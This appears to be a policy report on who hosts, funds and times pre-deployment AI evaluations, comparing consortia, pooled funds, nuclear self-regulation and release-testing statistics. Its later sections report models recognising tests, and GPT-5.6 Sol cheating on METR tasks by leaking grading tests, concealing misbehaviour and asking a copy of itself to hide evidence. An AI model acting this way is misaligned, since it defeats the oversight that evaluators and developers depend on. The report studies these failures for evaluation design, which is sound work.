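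The Forum's founders and several philanthropies pooled money in late 2023 to set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. Developers, regulators and academics can all use the test. The fund pays for research but does not hire anyone to examine a particular model.

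The fund also lost its independent manager when the nonprofit Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum then took over. That matters little for research grants, but if the fund had been paying evaluators, the developers' own association would have taken charge of choosing them.

### The evaluators' forum and MLCommons

Several third-party evaluators, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, launched the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. Members raise their own money and sign their own contracts, so any tests of unreleased models belong to individual members rather than the forum.

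A common standard could still strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can go to another, unless the others insist on the same terms. For the standard to work, evaluators must be willing to turn down access. METR and Transluce agreed to quite different terms with OpenAI in November 2026, which suggests they were still bargaining separately.

MLCommons, a nonprofit founded in 2020, has more than 125 member organisations, including chipmakers, universities and developers such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership fees provide much of its income. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of computing speed tests. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark with about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other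 half secret for official tests.

Automatic graders judge the answers, and the system receives one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". The middle grade, "good", means that it gave unacceptable answers at 0.5 to 1.5 times the rate of a reference built from small open models. A hospital or school can understand the grade without knowing much about AI. But AILuminate tests chatbots with single questions, so it cannot show whether a model could break into a network or deceive its users over a long task. A high grade is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model is safe to release. The companies whose products MLCommons grades also help fund it, although its mixed membership makes it harder for any one of them to bias the test in its favour.

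| Body | Members | Money | Published standards | Tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | $3 million in fiscal 2025, plus the research fund it manages | Guidance on assessment; draft scale for jailbreaks | None of its own |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Third-party evaluators | Members raise their own | AEF-1, on the conditions for an evaluation | Only by members, under their own contracts |
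| MLCommons | Companies, universities and nonprofits | Largely members' fees | AILuminate | First published grades covered models already available |

### A consortium with power to assign the work

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium that would bring developers and evaluators together, set standards, certify evaluators and advise governments. They listed only six third-party evaluators of large-scale risks at the time. They worried that these groups would duplicate each other's work on some dangers and neglect others, and that developers would pick the least demanding evaluator.

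A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would decide, mainly from the amount of computing involved, whether the model was at the frontier or resembled an earlier generation. Both kinds would face strict tests, but evaluators would also search a frontier model for new dangers throughout its training. The consortium would divide the work among certified evaluators according to their strengths, and each would write a report recommending approval or rejection. If an evaluator found an unexpected danger, the consortium would warn the other developers and could coordinate a joint pause.

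Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer options for governing the consortium but leave the final charter open. Their main model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the member states and other major funders decide on broad aims and budgets, and a body of researchers controls much of the daily work. Each state contributes in proportion to the size of its economy but has only one vote. Larger states have sometimes tried to use their contributions to gain more influence, mostly without success. The consortium could also have separate branches for research, certification and accreditation, as the Geosynthetic Institute does for the makers and users of fabrics that stabilise soil.

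To manage conflicts of interest, they suggest two kinds of membership. Members without a conflict would make decisions and write standards, while members with a real or apparent conflict could do neither. This would keep developers from voting on their own tests. It is less clear which group evaluators would belong to, since they would benefit from standards that suited their existing methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that expert panels with no stake in the outcome award the certificates, which would address part of this problem.

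The consortium might also hide each evaluator's identity from the developer, so that an evaluator could reject a model without fear of losing later work. The paper concedes that this may be unrealistic in such a small field. Anonymity would be impossible for an evaluator who works in the developer's offices.

Two of their other remedies involve the market for evaluations. The consortium could fix the price of each kind of test so that evaluators don't all specialise in the same tests, but this might need an exemption from American antitrust law. It could also issue only a few certificates for each kind of risk and make evaluators compete for them. Scarce certificates would give evaluators something to lose, but the consortium would be reluctant to withdraw one because there would be few evaluators to take over the work.

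Funding could come from developers, governments or both. Developers might pay evaluators, who would pass on part of the money as dues. Government money would reduce dependence on industry, but a government could threaten to cut it off. The paper warns that the consortium could turn into a lobby for its members, set standards it cannot enforce, or fail when one large contributor leaves.

Persuading developers to join would be the hardest part, because members would give up the right to choose their evaluators while rivals outside the consortium kept it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest starting with a few willing evaluators and a single developer if the full plan has too little support. That could test the procedures, but it would not show whether a developer would stay after a bad result. They also envisage governments requiring evaluation by certified members before deployment, which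 would remove the advantage of staying out.

### Separating payment from choice

A pooled fund is a more modest reform. Developers pay into it, and an administrator chooses the evaluators and pays them from the fund. A developer still bears the cost but, unlike Anthropic with Accenture, is no longer the evaluator's client.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes starting with a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. The paper estimates that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Two companies at the top of that range would contribute more than AISI's annual budget. The formula would need a rule for developers that rent their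 data centres, since much of the capital spending then appears in another company's accounts.

The Frontier Model Forum would gather the first contributors and provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement could also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. The fund would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and move them to a different company after a fixed period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie compare the plan to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection associations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

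A voluntary fund is weak because a company can stop paying into it. The company could no longer punish one evaluator for a harsh report, but it could withhold money from the fund, and the administrator would know that. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million for six years into a trust it cannot revoke. This protects the board while the money lasts, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

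They therefore want a law that requires developers to pay in advance. Fees would reflect the expected work, on a sliding scale by company size. The administrator would belong to the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in it. A public authority would approve the budget, and an outside auditor would check the accounts every year.

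To choose an evaluator, the administrator would invite licensed firms to submit plans for the work. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would exclude plans that were technically weak or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. If several firms qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object that a firm had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not pick a replacement. Payment would depend on completing agreed stages of the work. An evaluator would earn no more for a favourable report or for finding more faults, and the administrator would not need to see the findings.

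Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. An evaluator can be careless or biased no matter who pays, and a second test may be the only way to find out.

American law already makes companies pay for oversight in other fields. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Listed companies likewise pay for the board that inspects their auditors. But they still choose and pay the auditors themselves, so this precedent shows that a government can collect the money, not what would happen if someone else chose the auditors.

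### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested that question directly in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

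The trial ran for two years and covered 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

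Auditors in the old system mostly told the regulator what the factories wanted it to hear. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The difference persisted in comparisons of the same auditors under both systems, so the incentives probably caused it, rather than more honest people doing the work.

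In response, the factories cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This evidence is stronger than the credit-rating evidence because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems by lottery. But the reforms were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much central payment would have achieved without back-checks.

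AI evaluators hired by developers face the same incentive, and a fund would remove it. Back-checks could also work for many AI tests, since a second team can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that replication often concentrates on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. The readings just below the limit in Gujarat are a good reason to check results close to a threshold, but a fund should also check some results at random so that evaluators cannot predict which will be checked.

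Other parts of the trial would be harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against numerical limits, so a technician with the right instruments could check whether they had reported honestly. Evaluators have no comparable instrument for measuring scheming. Two honest teams may get different scores because they gave the model different amounts of help, as the national institutes discovered with Llama 3.1. If a fund paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed, it could discourage a team from using a new method that found something the others had missed.

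Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job, whereas AI has a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators, who specialise in different risks. A lottery might assign a biology group to test a model's hacking skills. The administrator could instead draw lots among the groups suited to each task, but some tasks may have only one qualified group.

Most importantly, the regulator in Gujarat could act on what it learned. It could order a factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report was a threat to a polluter. A fund for AI would give a developer less reason to change a release if nobody could act on the findings. It also wouldn't give evaluators access to the model, because even an evaluator chosen by lottery needs the developer to grant it.

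### How the nuclear industry policed itself

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent for a body that companies run themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that operated nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a standing institution that its members pay for, and all of them joined. INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other plants to inspect each site, usually about every two years.

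In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the operators complied partly because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. INPO also used embarrassment effectively, by rating each plant and revealing the ratings to the assembled chief executives. The head of a badly run company then had to face colleagues who knew he was putting their businesses at risk.

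Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and senior executives left. Its criticism had far more effect once the regulator had closed the plant and the company was losing money.

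The industry's mutual insurer added another incentive by requiring plants to belong to INPO and considering INPO's ratings when it set premiums. A poor rating could therefore raise a plant's premiums even when the regulator did nothing.

Plant staff could discuss mistakes candidly with colleagues from other companies because INPO's detailed reports stayed confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold INPO reports from the public. An AI body that worked this way might learn more from developers than one that published everything. But customers would have to trust an industry they could not check, which is harder to justify when no regulator can see the reports either.

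AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. The Hugging Face attack brought scrutiny to companies that had nothing to do with it, and another incident could lead to restrictions on all developers. But in 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. Frontier developers compete directly, and a visiting expert from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars. INPO also inspects plants that are already running, so it is a better model for regular reviews of a developer's monitoring and security than for a test that must finish before a launch.

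The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate to become an AI version of INPO, but it has no inspectors and no US regulator behind it with powers comparable to the nuclear regulator's. Insurers might be slow to fill the gap. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that pass credible evaluations, but acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure because one failure could cause losses around the world at once. They conclude that the law would first have to make developers clearly liable for the harm their models cause.

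## How speed and simplicity affect the use of a test for a release decision

A consortium or a pooled fund could change who tests a model and who pays, but the tests would still have to fit into the weeks before a launch. A thorough test may finish too late to inform the release decision, while a quick one may not provide enough evidence to justify a release.

### How much time evaluators get

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testers had recently had only days to assess models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, went through six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates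 AI development*. Windows Central reported that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. This is plausible for tests that software can run overnight, but some work is harder to automate. For example, OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialised data to see whether someone could misuse them to develop a biological weapon. This retraining requires custom datasets and outside experts, and according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models.

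In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, and many evaluations have no published duration, so these times may not be typical. The table shows the main times, along with Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra.

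| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks (OpenAI says 15 days) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
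| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

METR had only six days to test o1-preview in 2024 but three weeks to test GPT-5 in 2025, four months after the Financial Times article, so its testing time did not shrink steadily. It received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the launch, which roughly matches the 20 business days in the European code. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later.

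The 2026 figures come from other evaluators and are all about a week or less. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch but had less time for testing. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to the public than a rushed all-clear, although Anthropic released the model anyway. A short test can still leave time to act on the results if it starts early. For example, SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before OpenAI released it.

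Competition explains much of the hurry to release models. GPT-4 led for about a year on an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A developer that delays a launch by 20 business days could therefore lose more than half of a typical period in the lead. But Epoch AI counts models, not companies, so a developer can lose the lead to its own next model, which hurts it much less than losing to a competitor.

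### What a quick test offers and what it misses

In 2025 METR spent about one working day per model trying to get the best performance out of several DeepSeek and Qwen models. If a test is this quick, a developer can run it on the final version just before launch and again after every fix. Quick tests also make it practical to repeat a task many times, which helps to separate ability from luck.

Simple tests make it easier to compare models and to check a single score against a limit that everyone agreed on beforehand. A score above the limit is harder to dispute than a long report describing several moderate concerns.

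The main drawback of quick tests is that they cover little. Software can mark a maths answer or detect whether a model retrieved a hidden piece of text, but it is much less reliable at judging whether a plan for a biological experiment would work. Quick tests also tend to underestimate ability. METR warned that the DeepSeek and Qwen models might have performed much better with better software around them. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR had a similar concern about o3 and o4-mini after three weeks of work, because it had tested them only with simple agent software.

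Developers can also train for simple tests, sometimes by accident, because published questions and answers end up in training data. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, gave held-out tests more weight in its index to prevent gaming. It also described GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, as saturated, meaning that leading models score too highly for the test to separate them. A host that relies on quick tests therefore needs a steady supply of new and harder questions, which are slow to write.

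### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time an evaluator tries a test. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, an evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. It takes about 300 clean trials to rule out rates above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 could be too high, because if customers gave the model a million tasks a day in which the failure could occur, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

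Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result, one with no failures, should change an evaluator's mind. If an evaluator uses the 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark to test whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. An evaluator who began with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%. But if the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean trials would shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of ten.

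Simple tests are better than their critics suggest at checking for common faults, such as giving way to a well-known jailbreak. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a model could have either of two failure rates, one double the other, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. To rule out such rare failures, a developer needs another kind of evidence, such as proof that a separate safeguard would stop the harm.

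Skilled testing can provide more evidence from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, if dangerous models respond harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe models to half as many. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a week of expert work can provide more evidence than thousands of automated questions. The team must also succeed much more often against dangerous models than safe ones, because an attack that works on nearly every model provides almost no evidence about any of them.

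All these calculations assume independent trials, and test designers often break that assumption. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Claude, for example, used about 1,200 prompts, made by disguising 60 questions in various ways. If every prompt were independent, a result with no failures would have ruled out failure rates above 0.25%. If the disguises made no difference, the test had only 60 independent trials, and the limit would be 5%. The correct figure is somewhere in between, so an evaluator should report the number of distinct situations as well as the number of prompts.

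### A two-day screen before a twenty-day test

Suppose a host gives every model a screening test that takes 2 days, catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones. Any model the screening test doesn't clear gets a further 20-day test, which we assume for simplicity is always right. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 models if 10% of them were dangerous, and if 60% were.

| | 10% dangerous | 60% dangerous |
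|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught by the screen | 90 of 100 | 540 of 600 |
| Dangerous models wrongly cleared | 10 | 60 |
| Safe models cleared | 720 of 900 | 320 of 400 |
| Share of all models cleared in two days | 73% | 38% |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 1.4% | 16% |
| Average testing time | 7.4 days | 14.4 days |

When 10% of models are dangerous, the arrangement works well. About 73% of models finish in 2 days and the other 27% take 22 days, for an average of 7.4 days. Giving every model the 20-day test would take almost three times as long on average. However, a developer cannot plan a launch around the average. If these are working days, a model that needs both tests would take slightly longer than the 30-day maximum in the American voluntary scheme.

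When 60% of models are dangerous, 16% of those the same screening test clears are dangerous. The test is as accurate as before, but there are more dangerous models for it to miss and fewer safe ones for it to clear. To bring the share back to 1.4%, it would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous models. A host that accepts one dangerous model in every 100 cleared could rely on the original test only while fewer than about 7.5% of models are dangerous, or up to about 30% if it accepts five.

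Nobody knows what share of new models is dangerous, and the share varies by type of danger. But models' rapid progress on AISI's expert cyber tasks suggests that it can rise quickly. A screening test that was good enough when few models were likely to be dangerous may therefore stop being good enough, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

A quick test is not enough to clear a model when earlier models, the scale of training or a new training method make danger fairly likely, or when the possible harm is so great that even a 1.4% chance of missing it is unacceptable. In either case, the host should start the deep test at once and use the quick one only as an early warning.

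### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can make a screening test less reliable even when the calculation favours using it. In the earlier example, 10% of models are dangerous and the test catches 90% of those. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well throughout, it catches only 45% of them, and about 7% of the models it clears are dangerous.

Running more trials does not solve this problem. A model that recognises the test can behave well in all 3,000 trials for that same reason, so the trials are no longer independent. Kaur similarly argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the trials together can reveal. A clean result would then put an upper bound on the model's failure rate in tests, but not in ordinary use.

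Simple tests are especially easy for a model to recognise, because they are often short and self-contained, and many resemble published tests that the model may have seen in training. How often a model recognises them is hard to measure. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model scored better than Opus 4.5 on a measure of how often it says it is in a test. But other analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He expects later models to get better at this and to mention it less. A quick count of such remarks could therefore fall even as models recognise more tests.

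More time helps only if evaluators use it to collect different evidence, such as records of the model's ordinary use. More realistic scenarios may not be enough, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in AISI's simulation.

A quick behavioural test is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model lies in a test, the developer has something to investigate, although a model might behave in ways in an obvious simulation that it would not elsewhere.

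### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and measures how often it completes each one (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

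GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark the final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
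|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Estimate far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Each method has a justification and a serious flaw. Counting cheating as failure follows the rules of the task, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for a real skill, though not the one METR wanted to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the longer tasks, which would have been the most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

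If a developer had promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first scoring method, because the top of the interval is 40 hours. It would also pass on the central estimate under the second method, but the interval is so wide that the result would mean little. It would fail under the third. The choice of scoring method would therefore determine whether the developer released the model, even though all three methods use the same test of the same model.

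METR used the long-term trend in AI abilities and results on other benchmarks to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. This conclusion seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the other benchmark results. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information, so METR advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

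Time horizons can be hard to interpret even without cheating. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR updated its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed (METR, 2026). A threshold therefore has to specify which version of the test it uses.

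METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour are also difficult to turn into a simple score because a lower count of bad behaviour could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding. Besides cheating, the model had sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and in one incident it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported these problems. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that distinguishing safer models from those that are better at hiding requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

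### Agreeing on a threshold before the test

A developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to interpret a borderline result generously. This is harder if the developer and evaluator have already agreed in writing which score would delay the launch. They should also agree in advance how to count cheating.

METR already had a rule for scoring attempts that involved cheating, and that rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 11.3 hours. An evaluator that simply applied the rule would have reported a reassuring number that METR did not trust. The agreement should therefore also specify when a score is too uncertain to use. One possible rule is to start a deeper test whenever the confidence interval reaches the threshold, or when another reasonable way of scoring the same attempts would cross it. With a 100-hour threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed the deeper test.

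A threshold should also be well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The top of the range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was almost five times the bottom, so a threshold set exactly at the dangerous level would miss some models that were already dangerous. With a lower threshold, more safe models would have to take the slow test, but that adds days of testing, whereas releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to reverse.

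Blocking a release after a single failure makes sense only for severe harms. A model with a failure rate of 1% would fail about five times in 520 trials. If a model fails only once in those trials, under Kaur's method this is evidence that its true rate is closer to 0.5%. For common faults, the parties should agree on a maximum rate. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon even once, and a second team can reproduce the result, there is little reason to wait for an estimate of the failure rate before blocking the release.

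Kaur compares AI testing with medicine before regulators required drug companies to plan a trial's size and methods in advance. At that time, drugs were sometimes approved as safe because a small trial had found no side effects, with disastrous results in the case of thalidomide. AI developers could plan their tests in advance without a new law by publishing, before each test, the failure rate that a clean result would rule out.

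### Retesting after late changes

Developers often give evaluators an earlier checkpoint because the final model does not exist yet. METR said that in February 2025 it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before launch. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. That may often be true, but AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview could finish a simulated attack that the older one had always failed.

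Quick tests are well suited to checking whether slow test results from an early checkpoint hold for the final version. Evaluators can run the slow tests on the checkpoint and the quick ones on both versions. If the quick results match, the slow results probably still apply. If they differ, evaluators can repeat the parts of the slow tests that the change might affect.

A quick test can easily miss a modest change. Suppose a late adjustment doubles a model's failure rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, evaluators would need about 2,300 trials of each version. With 100 trials of each, they would expect one failure before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Developers should therefore tell evaluators what they changed. A new filter on the product calls for another safeguard test, while further training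 could affect almost anything.

Retesting also gives a developer more chances to pass. The screening test in the earlier example misses 10% of dangerous models. If each attempt were independent, a dangerous model would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A developer should be free to fix a fault and try again, but the evaluator should keep the earlier failures on record and use some new questions, since the developer may only have trained the model to pass the previous test.

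### Periodic reports in place of release tests

Evaluators would face less pressure if their work did not have to finish before a launch. METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company periodically "as an entity", instead of focusing on one model, and to combine the findings into public reports on the whole industry. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has since carried out one exercise in February and March 2026 and another between August and October. It still tests individual models too.

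When a test is the last obstacle to a launch, everyone involved has a reason to finish it quickly, and safety staff may drop more important work to meet the deadline. Periodic assessments instead follow a fixed schedule, so evaluators can plan their staffing and spend longer on difficult questions. They can also cover models that a company uses internally but may never release. Release tests follow the logic of car crash tests, where, as METR points out, the main danger is to the customer.

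The drawback is that reports go out of date. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its critical review of the report's section on automated research. By then Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.7 and announced Mythos Preview, so the review came too late to inform either decision. At the current pace of releases, assessing models every six months would leave two or three unassessed. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release, with monitoring of incidents and real use, because one-off checks go out of date.

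The two approaches work better together. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 also concluded that if OpenAI kept improving similar models in small steps, they were unlikely to become dangerous by automating AI research or by copying themselves and operating outside human control. Three months later, METR could address the narrower question of whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was one of those small steps. Its time horizon was only slightly longer than GPT-5's, which Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* gives as about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR also found no change in its design, training incentives or access to tools that would make it much riskier. The evaluation took two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5.

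A host could have evaluators carry out a deep assessment every few months and state how much more capable a model could become before their conclusion no longer applied. Each new release would then need only a quick test to check that it was still within that margin. A simple test would work well here because the deep assessment would already have given evaluators reason to think that most small updates are safe.

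The margin would have to be wide enough to cover the models the company expects to build before the next assessment. It would also need an expiry date, or a series of small steps could take a developer far beyond the model evaluators had studied. A new training method, a serious incident or an unexpected jump in scores should trigger another deep assessment immediately. The developer would then have to delay the release until the assessment was complete, and the time pressure would return.

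## Standing institutions and ad hoc coalitions compared

A host that runs a deep assessment every few months, with quick tests in between, must last from one model to the next, which favours a standing institution over an ad hoc coalition. But in the seven cases, permanence did not give evaluators either the deepest access or power over a launch.

| Case | Access | Independence | Speed | Authority | Staying power |
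|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | Models already on sale, with some filters off | Each tested a rival and chose its own tests | Six weeks at most | None | One round; no known second |
| UK AISI | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Public money; its department also promotes industry | Often a week or less | None over launches | Keeps its staff and tests; no statute |
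| US agencies | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Public money; officials can halt publication | Up to 30 days in the voluntary review | Export controls, not tied to a test | Testing continued through political upheaval |
| Network of institutes | Mostly open models | Public bodies that need no permission to test open models | About two months for the pilot | None | Permanent members, temporary exercises |
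| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and records, some staff | Developer chooses them; some take no payment | Six days to four months, or open-ended | Limited to what they can publish | Depends on the developer |
| Evaluators under law | Illinois auditors have a right to necessary materials | Developer usually chooses and pays | Mostly yearly; 20 business days in the EU code | European Commission can withdraw a model | Set in law, but several duties start in 2028 or later |
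| Common bodies and funds | None of their own before release | Proposed funds would separate payment from choice | Untested | Only what members accept | Several bodies exist; the assessment fund does not |

Permanence does not guarantee an evaluator more access or authority. METR has seen more of Anthropic's internal systems than the public institutes usually see of any developer's, and it gained that access through short exercises and a new agreement. AISI has permanent staff but cannot delay a launch. The American government has taken models offline, but it did not link the decision to a test.

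The clearest example of a review delaying a release comes from inside a developer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that a trial revealed that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said its requests for more data before a final review had held up other models too, and that the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee. The committee clearly benefits from reviewing models before launch, and an outside host could share some of that influence if OpenAI agreed to put the host's findings before the committee in time. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready.

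Permanence matters most for sustaining evaluations over time, but even there standing institutions and ad hoc coalitions overlap. METR is a permanent nonprofit that works through temporary agreements, and the network's permanent members form a new group for each exercise. Asking which parts of an evaluation should last is therefore more useful than choosing between the two forms.

### What a permanent host has ready

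A permanent host can have its contracts, secure rooms, cleared staff, held-out tests and past results ready when a model arrives. METR lacked some of these in its early years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's work with developers as informal pilots with no commitment to future access. METR grew out of the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 before release. That team said that to judge the risks reliably, it would need the final version and would have to retrain the model itself.

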